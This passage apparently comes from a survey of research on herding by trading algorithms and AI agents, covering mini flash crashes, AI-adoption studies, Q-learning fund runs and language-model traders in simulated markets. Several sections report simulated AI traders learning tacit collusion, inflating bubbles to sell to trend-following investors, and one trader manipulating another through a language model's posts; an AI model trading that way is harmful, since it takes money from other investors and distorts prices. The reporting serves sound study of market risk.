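Some researchers have looked for herding in very small, very fast crashes. In 2013 the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues argued that many sudden spikes and drops in American share prices, too brief for a person to react to, came from groups of algorithms interacting. *Collective synchronization and high frequency systemic instabilities in financial markets* (2015) notes a rival explanation, that these "mini flash crashes" are an unintended result of regulation and of trading being split among many exchanges.

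The rival explanation is based on how American rules treat an order that could trade on several exchanges. In general, the rules protect only the best bid on each exchange, not the lower bids behind it. Suppose exchanges A, B and C each have a best bid of $20.00 for 100 shares. The next bid is $19.99 on A and B, but $19.80 on C. A trader in a hurry to sell 1,000 shares must fill all three $20.00 bids, but may then sell the remaining 700 shares on C at $19.80. In the public record, the price drops 1% within a few thousandths of a second, then recovers fully when the next trade takes place on A or B.

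A single impatient seller can cause this kind of crash. Herding may explain some tiny crashes and a single seller others, so counting them is a poor way to measure how often algorithms herd. Telling the two causes apart requires data on each order's type and the bids available elsewhere at that instant.

### Studies of AI use

Evidence on learned systems is newer and much less direct. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund pointed to heavier trading by AI-driven exchange-traded funds during the March 2020 market turmoil as a possible sign of herding. But the amount a fund trades doesn't show whether it is buying or selling, or whether it trades the same assets as other funds, and almost every kind of investor had reason to trade more that month. A convincing test would compare the direction of trades by AI-driven funds with the direction of trades by similar funds run by people,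 in more than one crisis.

Sabkha and Jbir, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, studied the daily share prices of major American financial firms from 2010 to 2025. They measured herding by the spread of the firms' returns each day. Suppose three shares normally move 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market falls 6%, they should fall 3%, 6% and 9%. If they instead fall 5%, 6% and 7%, the spread is unusually narrow, which economists who use this method take as a sign that investors are selling without distinguishing between companies.

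The study measured AI use by analyzing the text of the firms' annual reports. AI adoption did not increase herding on average. In falling markets, however, herding was stronger when the firms' overall use of AI was higher, particularly after 2017. Higher use was also associated with less stress in the financial system in normal times.

The main problem is that these measures describe different groups. The annual reports show how much a bank says about AI, while the spread of returns reflects the decisions of everyone who trades the bank's shares. A bank may use AI to detect fraud while the investors selling its shares use none. Mentions of AI also increase over time, so measured AI use rises alongside other changes after 2017, such as the growth of index funds. The downturns after that date include the pandemic and the American regional bank failures of 2023, when investors had good reasons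 to sell many financial shares together. The study finds a pattern but does not show that AI caused it.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, measured how similar investors' holdings are. Large American investment managers must report many of their holdings every quarter, and Meng and Chen used 99.5 million of these entries, covering 2013 to 2024. They scored each pair of portfolios from 0, for no holdings in common, to 1, for identical proportions. Among managers with at least $500 million, the average score rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 from then until 2022. It reached 0.131 in mid-2020, during the pandemic.

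Portfolios can become more alike without any trading. If two funds each have 10% of their money in Apple and no other holdings in common, and Apple's price triples while their other shares stay flat, each ends up with 25% in Apple. Shares of the largest American companies rose faster than most in these years. Meng and Chen report checks that leave out the biggest companies and control for index tracking, but similar holdings at the end of a quarter are still only indirect evidence of similar trading.

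The link to AI is weaker still. The main evidence is that the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in 196 company filings in 2013 and 7,648 in 2020, while portfolios grew more alike. The reported correlation between the yearly counts and portfolio similarity is 0.55. With only 10 to 12 years of data, that correlation would not normally be significant at the strict level the paper reports.

Meng and Chen also tried to isolate the effect of AI with an instrument, much as Chaboud and colleagues had used trading floors. They predicted each manager's exposure to AI from how much the manager had held in the 50 most widely owned securities before 2016 and how similar other managers' portfolios were becoming. This method works only if the instrument predicts AI use, but the results appear to show that it predicts how similar a manager's portfolio is to others'. Managers who already held popular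 shares would have followed the general trend in holdings with or without AI.

Meng and Chen estimate that AI makes losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger. They use a feedback multiplier, 1 / (1 − r), with r between 0.15 and 0.35, which has the same form as the one for portfolio insurance. They inferred one of the inputs, a 70% share of institutions using AI, from the growing similarity of portfolios, the trend that AI is supposed to explain. Their minute-by-minute crash figures come from the model, not from market data. The 18% to 54% range is therefore best read as what the model implies under certain assumptions.

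### What trading data leave out

A public record of a trade normally gives the price, the quantity, the time and the venue. EBS's data also showed whether a computer was involved, and British regulators' data also named the firm. The regulators who studied May 6, 2010 could follow individual accounts. None of these sources records which model produced an order, what data the model was trained on or what instructions it received.

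A firm's name is a poor guide to which model placed an order, because one firm may run several unrelated models and one model may place orders for hundreds of firms. Suppose 40 accounts sell the same share within a second of a headline. They may share a language model, a news service or a loss limit, or they may have independently reached the same correct conclusion. The trades look identical in all four cases, but replacing the shared model would help only in the first. Meng and Chen mention a 67% after-hours jump in the share price of the ride-hailing company Lyft after a typographical error. Traders acted on the same wrong signal, but prices alone can't show how many of the buyers were learned trading systems or whether those systems had anything in common.

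Small groups of agents running the same model are especially hard to detect. If a market's net orders typically swing by $100 million a minute, and the group adds an unrelated swing of $5 million, the total swings by √(100² + 5²), or about $100.1 million. Even if all the agents in the group made identical decisions, their effect on the total would be too small to notice. It would become visible only if the group grew much larger, or on a day when other traders withdrew.

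Better data alone wouldn't show whether AI causes firms to trade alike. Firms that adopt AI early differ from other firms in size, speed and strategy, and they may have traded alike before adopting it. Researchers need an event that changes AI use for reasons unrelated to the market, as the arrival of Chi-X changed high-frequency trading. Meng and Chen cite work that used Italy's ban on ChatGPT in this way to study the effects of AI in finance. An outage at one model provider during trading hours could offer a more precise test. If the provider's customers trade less alike while its model is unavailable, and other firms don't, the shared model probably contributes to their similarity. Researchers would need to know which trading firms were customers, and firms currently have little reason to disclose this.

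## Reinforcement-learning traders that arrive at the same behaviour

In a simulation, unlike in trading records, researchers know which program placed each order and how it learned to trade. Two groups of economists have simulated traders that learn by trial and error, and in both sets of experiments, programs that could not communicate settled on the same behavior. This behavior lost the programs money in a simulated investment fund but raised their profits at other traders' expense in a simulated market.

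### How Q-learning works

Both groups used Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each state, meaning a situation it can recognize, such as "the price fell in the last minute". Each column is an action, such as buying or selling. Each cell holds a Q-value, the program's estimate of the reward it will earn, now and later, by taking that action in that state. After each action the program updates one cell:

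New Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + ρ × best Q in the next state)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the latest experience, and the discount factor ρ is the weight on future rewards. Suppose a program's estimate for buying after a price fall is 10. It buys, makes a profit of 2 and reaches a state whose best action has an estimate of 12. If α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the new estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.9 × 12) = 10.28. The program works without a theory of the market, and other traders affect it only through the states and rewards it encounters.

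The program sometimes acts at random, because it might never find a better action if it always took the one with the highest estimate. Programmers call this exploration and usually reduce it over time because experiments cost money.

Reduced exploration makes underestimates last longer than overestimates. A program that overestimates an action's value keeps taking the action, earns less than expected and corrects the estimate, but a program that underestimates it avoids the action and rarely gets the data it needs to correct the estimate. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either.

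### A run on a simulated fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, studied a game in which 50 investors each own one share of a mutual fund. Thirty of them must decide whether to redeem the share now for $1 or stay invested, and the other 20 always stay. To pay out $1, the fund has to sell assets worth $1.25, because hurried sales fetch poor prices. The investors who stay bear that cost. Their return also depends on the strength of the fund's investments, θ, which in the experiments ranged from 0.4 to 1. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives:

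Payoff from staying = $2 × θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

If nobody else redeems, staying pays 2θ dollars, which is more than $1 when θ is above 0.5. If the other 29 active investors all redeem, staying pays only about 1.31θ dollars, which is more than $1 only when θ is above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77). Everyone should therefore redeem when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above 0.77, whatever the others do.

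Between these values, both "all stay" and "all redeem" are equilibria, meaning that no investor can gain by switching alone. For example, when θ is 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if everyone stays but $0.79 if the other 29 redeem. Bank runs have the same structure, since it makes sense to withdraw if everyone else is withdrawing.

Anand and colleagues trained 30 Q-learning investors together for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The learning rate was 0.1. Each round was a separate decision, so the update had no term for future states. Each investor's chance of choosing at random began at 100% and fell to about 37% after 100,000 rounds and below 1% by the end.

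When the fund's return was certain, all the Q-learners redeemed if θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was higher. An investor who expected each of the others to redeem or stay with equal probability would choose the same cutoff, and this is close to how the others behave early in training.

The researchers then added a risk of default. The fund paid its full return with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing, which left the average payoff from staying unchanged. Investors who care only about the average should have behaved as before, but the Q-learners kept redeeming at values of θ up to about 0.85, even though staying was better above 0.77 no matter what the others did.

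The update formula shows how this can happen. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying pays $2 four times out of five and $1.60 on average. If a program's estimate is $1.60, one default lowers it to 0.9 × $1.60 = $1.44. Five defaults in a row lower it to $0.94, less than the certain $1 from redeeming. Such a streak has only a 1-in-3,125 chance of starting in any given round, but training lasts many rounds, and defaults that are close together but not consecutive can have the same effect. A default also lowers the estimate of every program that stayed, so their estimates fall together.

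Once the others are redeeming too, the mistake is hard to undo. A program that tries staying again now earns at most $1.31, which raises its estimate only from $0.94 to $0.98. The estimate needs a second success to rise above $1, and the next default pushes it back below. In the simulations with θ at 0.8, the programs at first learned correctly to stay, then drifted back toward redeeming as defaults accumulated. The drift began sooner when the learning rate was higher.

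The result depends heavily on how bad a default is. When investors recovered $0.75 instead of nothing and the average return was held constant, the cutoff for redeeming fell by about 0.2, and the programs no longer redeemed where staying was clearly better. Anand and colleagues expect that redeeming would still prevail if training lasted long enough. In another version, all 50 investors could redeem, and if the fund ran out of cash, those at the back of the queue got nothing. This made redeeming riskier, but it hurt those who stayed even more, and redemptions continued up to about 0.95. Few mutual funds have a 20% chance of becoming worthless, so the version with partial recovery is probably the better guide to ordinary funds.

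### Language models in the same fund

Anand and colleagues also gave the decision to 30 separate copies of R1-0528, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. Each copy received the payoff formula and made one choice, without any training in the game. The researchers set the model to give the least random answers possible.

All of these investors redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and stayed when it was above 0.77, so none of them ran from a strong fund. The risk of default made almost no difference because the model compared average payoffs, which it calculated correctly. When θ is 0.6, for instance, staying and redeeming pay the same if exactly 20 others redeem, and the model gave that number in its written reasoning.

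In the middle range, the copies disagreed. The researchers used another language model to sort the written reasoning by what each copy expected the others to do. At a θ of 0.55, the copies that expected everyone to choose the more profitable outcome stayed. Others redeemed because they expected everyone to play safe, assumed that the others were equally likely to stay or leave, or prepared for the worst case. As θ rose, more copies expected the others to stay. All 30 copies had identical instructions, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make them reason differently. Traders that share a model therefore don't necessarily make the same trade, at least when the problem has no single right answer.

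The copies agreed more on which rule to follow when each received a private, slightly inaccurate signal of θ instead of the true value. In theory, such signals leave only one equilibrium, in which investors redeem if their signal is below a cutoff, here about 0.57. All 30 copies reasoned that the others would follow a rule of this kind. When the true value was 0.55 and signals could be off by up to 0.05, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, because their signals fell on different sides of the cutoff.

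This agreement may partly reflect the model's training data, since the cutoff rule is a well-known result in economics and some of its written reasoning named the type of game. When the researchers removed every reference to funds and money from the instructions, fewer copies redeemed in the middle range. Real investors, unlike these copies, don't receive a formula for their payoffs.

In the original simulations, less accurate private signals led to more redemptions by the Q-learners than theory predicts, although Anand and colleagues later described the Q-learners as unresponsive to such signals. Without default risk, however, differences in private information were enough to stop the Q-learners from all redeeming together near the cutoff, even though they all used the same algorithm. Some redeemed and others stayed, even after long training.

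### How two traders learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied Q-learners whose shared behavior was profitable. In each round of their simulated market, two informed traders learn exactly what an asset will pay at the end of the round and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. A third group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the informed and random orders.

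A simplified example shows why the informed traders would like to hold back. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1.

| Orders of traders A and B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| Both buy 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| A buys 4, B buys 3 | $7 | $20 | $15 |

If both buy 4, neither can gain by changing its order alone, so this is the competitive outcome. A cartel would have each buy 3, because smaller orders raise the price less, but each would then have a reason to cheat by buying more. Economists call it tacit collusion when traders hold back like this without an agreement. Dou and colleagues found that their programs earned more than competitive profits at every level of random trading they tested, and identified two mechanisms that produce this result.

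The first, price-triggered punishment, appeared when there was little random trading and many investors ignored news. The two programs placed small orders as long as the last price had been near its usual level for an asset of that value. After an unusually large price move, both placed large orders for a round or two, which lowered both programs' profits. A program that cheats by placing a larger order moves the price and triggers this response, which makes cheating unprofitable in the long run.

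The programs can learn this behaviour without understanding the reasoning behind it. Early in training, when the other trader acts mostly at random, large orders look best. As exploration fades, both programs place large orders, prices move a lot, and the programs learn that this state is unprofitable. A large order placed when prices are calm leads immediately back to that state, so its estimated value falls below that of a small order. Both programs then switch to small orders when prices are calm and keep placing large ones after a big move.

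Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding an unexpected random order after training. An extra order equal to 0.25% of a program's typical order had no effect on what the programs did next. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similar bursts of heavy trading, as one would expect from a trigger. When they retrained the programs without access to the previous price, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that the programs had been using the price to respond to each other.

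The other mechanism was a shared learning bias, which appeared when random trading was heavy or when few investors ignored the news. Large orders then had very uneven results, because random traders could push the price the same way and cause a big loss. After a few such losses, a program stopped placing large orders and never learned that they were better on average, which is another case of the hot stove effect. When the researchers forced one program to trade more heavily for a round, the other did not respond, so no threat of punishment was keeping their orders small.

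A program benefits from this bias only if its rival has it too. In the example, a trader who buys 3 makes $18 if the other also buys 3 but only $15 if the other buys 4. One better learner could take profits from the rest. Dou and colleagues argue that programs may not compete to learn better, because programs allowed to choose their own learning rates settled on cruder learning. That seems less likely among real firms, whose engineers are paid to find improvements and can test them against past data.

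Higher profits alone are weak evidence of collusion in this experiment. The programs could choose only among 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one (2.9 to 4.1 units in the example). Two traders choosing among these sizes at random would earn about $17.40 each on average, compared with $16 under competition. The tests with price shocks rule out random choice as the explanation when noise is low. When noise is high, it is harder to distinguish a bias toward small orders from choices that noise has made nearly arbitrary.

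With little noise, the programs earned about 10% more than under competition. The investors who ignored news bore most of the cost when price triggers sustained the profits, and noise traders bore it when learning bias did. Prices also became less informative and the market less liquid. In the example, the price reflects $8 of the $12 of good news under competition but only $6 under a cartel. The price moves too little after news, the opposite of amplification.

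Colliard reports in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* that programs setting prices as market makers stopped exploring too soon and settled on uncompetitive prices, which can make investors pay more.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that the word "collusion" implies a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues say that their programs had no agreement, communication or intent, and they define collusion by its results. Under their definition, traders collude when their profits are above the competitive level and each could gain in the short term at the others' expense. Both mechanisms meet this definition, but only price-triggered punishment works like a cartel, since traders with a shared learning bias are making the same mistake and happen to profit from it.

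The same kind of mistake caused the run on the simulated fund. In both experiments, bad luck taught programs to be too cautious. In the trading game, a cautious trader leaves more profit for its rival, so the two do better when both are cautious. This tacit collusion harms their trading partners. In the fund game, a cautious investor takes its money out, which forces costly sales and hurts everyone who stays, so a run harms the learners as well.

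### Programs that plan ahead

The Q-learners in these experiments only reacted to past results. In later work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave reinforcement-learning traders a planning component, which lets them anticipate how a trade will change the market they face later. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presented the work to a general audience.

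This simulated market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, as the portfolio insurers of 1987 did. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $105. If informed traders together buy enough to push the price to $107, the positive-feedback investors may start buying and raise it to $112. The informed traders can then sell to them at a profit, and the price falls back to $105. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes this pattern in the simulations. The programs amplified a real rise in value, then sold until the price returned to that value. Programs without the planning component did not do this.

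Coordinating on such a scheme is harder than agreeing to place small orders, for two reasons given in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026). Once a large bubble has formed, each trader wants to sell before the others, so the plan tends to fail. And if a trader doesn't join in and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. When positive-feedback trading was strong, the planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, using a more elaborate version of the price trigger. They could also profit from falls by driving the price too low and then buying back.

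Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the worry that learned trading systems amplify price shocks. But the programs can produce the bubble only when other investors chase price moves, and the model also assumes that the traders who would normally bet against a bubble have limited means to do so. Human traders can also exploit predictable buyers and sellers, as some did in 1987 by selling ahead of the insurers. The experiment adds evidence that programs can learn to do this jointly without anyone instructing them to.

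### From simulated games to real markets

Dou and colleagues note that the Securities and Exchange Commission has already approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning. Goldstein argues that experiments with AI traders are more credible than those with people, because a program has no awareness of whether it is in a laboratory or a market. But a program can still learn different behaviour in a real market if that market differs from the simulation.

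The main collusion experiments had only two informed traders, and in the researchers' theory collusion weakens as the number grows. In the example with $12 of good news, a trader who breaks a two-member cartel can raise its profit for that round by about an eighth, while one who breaks a ten-member cartel can triple it. The small number of traders is less of a concern in the fund experiment, which had 30 learners.

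The trading programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds of training before their behavior stopped changing. At one round a second, the quickest runs would take more than three years of American stock market hours and the slowest about 8,500 years. At a thousand rounds a second, they would take from less than a day to about eight and a half years. A firm could train its program in a private simulation instead, but price-triggered punishment works only if the other traders respond in a compatible way, and in the experiments the two programs had learned side by side. Shared learning bias doesn't require this, so two firms could acquire it separately by training similar programs on similarly noisy data.

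The simulated markets were also stationary: the chances of good and bad news never changed. In a real market, a program has to give more weight to recent data because old patterns stop working. That could leave programs too little time to learn price triggers. It could also make the hot stove effect worse, since faster forgetting strengthened the learning bias in the trading experiments and a higher learning rate brought on the run sooner in the fund experiment.

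In each experiment, the programs were near copies of one another. Anand and colleagues gave all of their Q-learners the same settings, and in the main trading experiments both programs had the same learning and exploration rates. Dou and colleagues consider this uniformity helpful but not necessary for collusion. Anand and colleagues did not mix Q-learners with language models in one fund, although a real fund could well have both kinds of investor.

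The most artificial feature may be that the programs learned only from the actions they took. A real investor who has left a fund can look up what it earned afterward and see that leaving was a mistake. A program that used this information could correct its estimate without staying in the fund, which would remove much of the reason for the run. This correction is harder for large trades, because the record doesn't show how the price would have responded to an order the program never placed.

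## How alike language models trade

Even different language models might trade alike from the start because they were trained on much of the same text, unlike Q-learners, which begin with no knowledge of markets and can only become similar as they trade. Researchers have begun to test this by giving several language models the same market situations and comparing their orders.

### The part of an order that mispricing does not explain

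Traders who all buy an underpriced share make its price more accurate. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, therefore looked for similarity in what is left of each order after subtracting the response to mispricing:

Order = λ × (fair value − price) + remainder

Here λ is the number of shares a model typically buys for each dollar of underpricing, estimated separately for each model. If λ is 1.5 and the share is underpriced by $20, the model would buy 30 shares in response to the mispricing. If it orders 38, the remainder is 8. The extra shares might reflect a recent price rise, an analyst's opinion or a tendency learned in training, and buying them isn't necessarily a mistake. But when remainders are correlated between traders, they don't cancel out across a large group.

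Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied in mispricing, price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, then calculated the correlation between the residuals for each of the 21 pairs of models. They compared these correlations with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam of knowledge and reasoning, and their ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Both measure general capability rather than trading skill.

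Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Capability and a shared company together accounted for just under half of the variation in correlation between pairs when capability was measured by votes, and 58% when it was measured by the exam. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself.

The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021. Ross and colleagues calculated that the variance of the average remainder would not fall below 0.010, however many such models were included, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between remainders. At that correlation, averaging the remainders of even thousands of traders would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging those of two independent traders.

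### How much 21 pairs can show

The relation with capability is less certain than its statistics suggest, because a standard regression treats the 21 pairs of models as independent observations. Each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can shift six correlations at once.

The finding about companies is weaker still. The experiment used seven models, but the paper lists eight, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any seven of these include only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out a moderate effect. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano also ranks very differently on the two measures of capability, third of the eight by votes and seventh by exam score.

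Even if the relation is real, stronger models may not share more opinions. A weak model that answers partly at random can't correlate highly with any other model, so stronger models may look more alike only because they answer more consistently. Their orders would still cancel less in a market. A more serious problem is that a straight line only crudely describes how traders respond to mispricing. If every model stops increasing its order once the mispricing is large, fitting a line leaves similar residuals for all of them, even though they all respond to fair value.

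*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) did find a clear benefit from mixing models. Agents from four model families bet on the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.68 when they ran the same model and 0.40 when they ran different ones. Ten agents were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters with the same model and 2.2 with different ones. A market of ten copies of one model was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%. Some of the correlation probably comes from the questions, because a hard question misleads unrelated forecasters too.

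These figures all come from controlled tests. Ren and colleagues found no study that applies measures of herding to agents in live trading.

### More agents, better or worse prices

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in a single share. Its fair value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to $90 after two thirds. The traders were a mix of language-model agents and noise traders. Each agent received recent prices, its own cash and share holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of fair value. After each round the price moved in proportion to purchases minus sales, divided by the number of traders.

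Each run used copies of one model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The researchers kept the path of fair value, the pricing rule and the bid-ask spread the same while replacing more and more noise traders with agents. They repeated each setting five times with different random numbers.

With all three models, prices stayed closer to fair value as the share of agents grew. When every trader was an agent, the average error was about $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, left the largest error because it responded least to mispricing, while Gemini responded most strongly.

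The noise traders ignored fair value, so almost anyone who could read the estimate would have improved on them. The result is still a good counterexample to the idea that identical traders must destabilize a market.

In the next experiment, every agent received eight market comments each round. In one version the comments were generic and mixed, and the agents still kept prices closer to fair value than noise traders did. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of fair value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to use a lower figure. If the estimate is $120 and the price is $100, an agent that follows the comments values the share at around $90 and sells when it should buy.

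The pricing error now grew with the share of agents. When all the traders were agents, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of only noise traders. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were generic, but with misleading comments only 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. This experiment used the same two Claude models plus Gemini 2.0 Flash, and repeated each setting only three times.

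Volatility rose with the share of agents in both versions. Some of the increase may be harmless, because a price that follows fair value from $100 to $120 has to move more than one that does not.

The researchers deliberately gave every agent the same misleading comments. Agents running ten unrelated models might have failed in the same way if each tended to treat what it read as true. The experiment is good evidence that a shared false signal can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but it doesn't test whether reliance on one model made the damage worse. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to mix models or give the agents different comments. The market also had no informed trader, such as an investor who had read the company's accounts, who could ignore the comments and buy the underpriced share.

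Ross and colleagues' theory distinguishes shared models from shared information. It divides the variance of the remainder into a part common to agents from the same model family, a part common to all agents and a part specific to each agent. If these make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance, two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families 0.2. Mixing families removes only the first part. False news that reaches everyone increases the second part, as do identical starting portfolios, which make agents run out of cash at about the same time.

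A trader might also create the misleading commentary for profit. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a reinforcement-learning trader controlled a language model's posts on a simulated social network. The trader learned to manipulate another trader that followed sentiment on the network, which raised its own profit by about 50%.

### Low copying and high correlation

None of these tests shows whether agents copy one another. Hansen and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, studied copying directly in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, first released in September 2025. They repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, replacing its subjects, 32 finance professionals in London, with language models.

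In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader sees earlier traders' decisions and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before learning the signal, the trader must choose an action for a good signal and one for a bad signal. A trader who would buy either way is ignoring the signal. If most earlier trades were also purchases, the researchers count this as herding in the strict sense of copying.

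In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so ignoring the signal is never profitable. If there has been one purchase, for example, the price rises from 50 to 70. The asset is then worth about 84 on average to a trader with a good signal and 50 to a trader with a bad one, so the trader should buy with a good signal and sell with a bad one. In the other version, the market maker thinks there has probably been no news and adjusts the price slowly. The traders know there has been news, so after several purchases it can be profitable to buy even with a bad signal.

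Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro separately and averaged the results.

| Decision | Professionals, full price adjustment | Models, full price adjustment | Professionals, slow price adjustment | Models, slow price adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
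| Same trade on either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| – of which with the majority (herding) | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| No trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The models never herded, and the professionals herded in only about one decision in twenty, so the difference was small. Hansen and Lee estimated the professionals' rate by simulation because the original study did not report it in this form. The models differed much more from people in how consistently they followed their own signals.

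The models' explanations suggest that they avoided copying partly by mistake. In nearly two thirds of cases, they valued the asset at 70 after a good signal or 30 after a bad one, ignoring the information in earlier trades. For example, after four purchases and one sale in the version with slow prices, the asset was worth 96 on average with a good signal and 83 with a bad one. The price was 62, so a trader should have bought either way, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have sold on a bad signal because it valued the asset at 30.

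This shared shortcut can produce identical trades without any copying, because every agent that uses it sells once the price rises above 70, whatever its private signal. This explains the 9.4% of decisions in which the models made the same trade on either signal. Those trades all went against the majority. In one round, every Claude 3.5 agent chose not to trade on a bad signal when the price was 30. One agent's stated reason was that the asset's expected value was also 30.

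Even without such errors, traders who never copy may place highly correlated orders. Suppose each trader buys one unit on a good signal and sells one on a bad signal. If each has an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, any two of them agree 58% of the time, and the correlation between their decisions is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. If they all receive the same signal, the correlation is 1. Traders in the laboratory receive separate signals because the experiment is designed to detect copying, but agents in a real market may subscribe to the same news feed. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that if traders also use AI to decide whether news is good or bad, their signals will become more alike.

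Another of their tests shows how a shared interpretation can go wrong. The original signals were white for good and blue for bad. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, contrary to the usual meaning of these colors in Western markets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded against its signal in every decision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected, and Nova Pro was mostly unaffected. In a market of Claude 3.5 agents, all of them would have traded in the wrong direction, while a mixture of the four models would have avoided much of the error.

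The models' reluctance to copy may also depend on their instructions. Hansen and Lee also ran a version whose prompt told the models when following the crowd was profitable. When prices adjusted slowly, these models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Because the prompt explained when herding was profitable, the test doesn't show that a model trained for profit would discover herding by itself. When Hansen and Lee simulated longer markets with these agents, the typical price reached fair value faster than with the original agents. In a few runs, however, early signals were wrong, the agents followed one another, and the price stayed almost 100 units from fair value.

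All of these markets were designed to be calm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that experiments have not yet tested how the agents' behavior changes under market stress.

### Different prompts and different models

Copies of one model can follow very different strategies if their instructions differ. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) used GPT-4o for every language-model trader in a simulated order book and gave each a short description of its role, such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker. The agents kept to their roles even when this lost them money. Thousands of agents that share a model may therefore trade less alike than the shared model alone would suggest, if their owners have different goals. If most owners ask for the highest profit, the prompts will add little variety.

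Prompts can also cause a shared bias. In two of Lopez-Lira's markets, the share was worth $28, and the price started at $14 in one and $56 in the other. The low price rose to fair value within 15 rounds, but the high price stayed far above it. Two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic, none were told to be pessimistic, and agents could not sell short, so the traders and rules chosen may explain the difference more than GPT-4o does. Lopez-Lira warns that similar models and prompts could produce destabilizing trades, but did not measure the correlation between agents.

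Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, compared models in a type of experiment that regularly produces price bubbles among people. Twenty copies of a model traded a share for 30 rounds. Its fair value was always 14, which any trader could calculate from the dividends and the interest rate. Prices typically stayed within about 1 of fair value in markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The typical error was about 4 with Grok-2 and 5 with GPT-3.5. For the average price in 19 markets of human traders, it was about 21. Gemini 1.5 Pro instead traded the share below its value. The agents' strategies also varied less than people's.

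In a market with four copies each of six models, prices stayed near fair value in two runs and formed a bubble in the third. Three runs are too few to tell whether such bubbles are rare or common.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, provide better evidence on mixed markets. They tested 15 models in a market where six agents forecast the next price, and the average forecast largely determines the current one:

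Price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts the fair value of 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 120, the price is about 117, so optimistic forecasts are nearly self-fulfilling. The agents earned money for accurate forecasts.

In markets of identical agents, five models produced bubbles, in which the price exceeded five times fair value for at least three rounds. With three others, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, prices stayed at or very near fair value. The remaining seven avoided bubbles but made biased forecasts. Almost every model behaved the same way each time, so one test was largely enough to predict what a market of its copies would do.

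A market with six different models was much less predictable. Only two of the six formed bubbles when trading with their own copies, but the mixed market produced bubbles in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm period. Agents that had stayed at fair value among their own copies began to follow the trend once others did.

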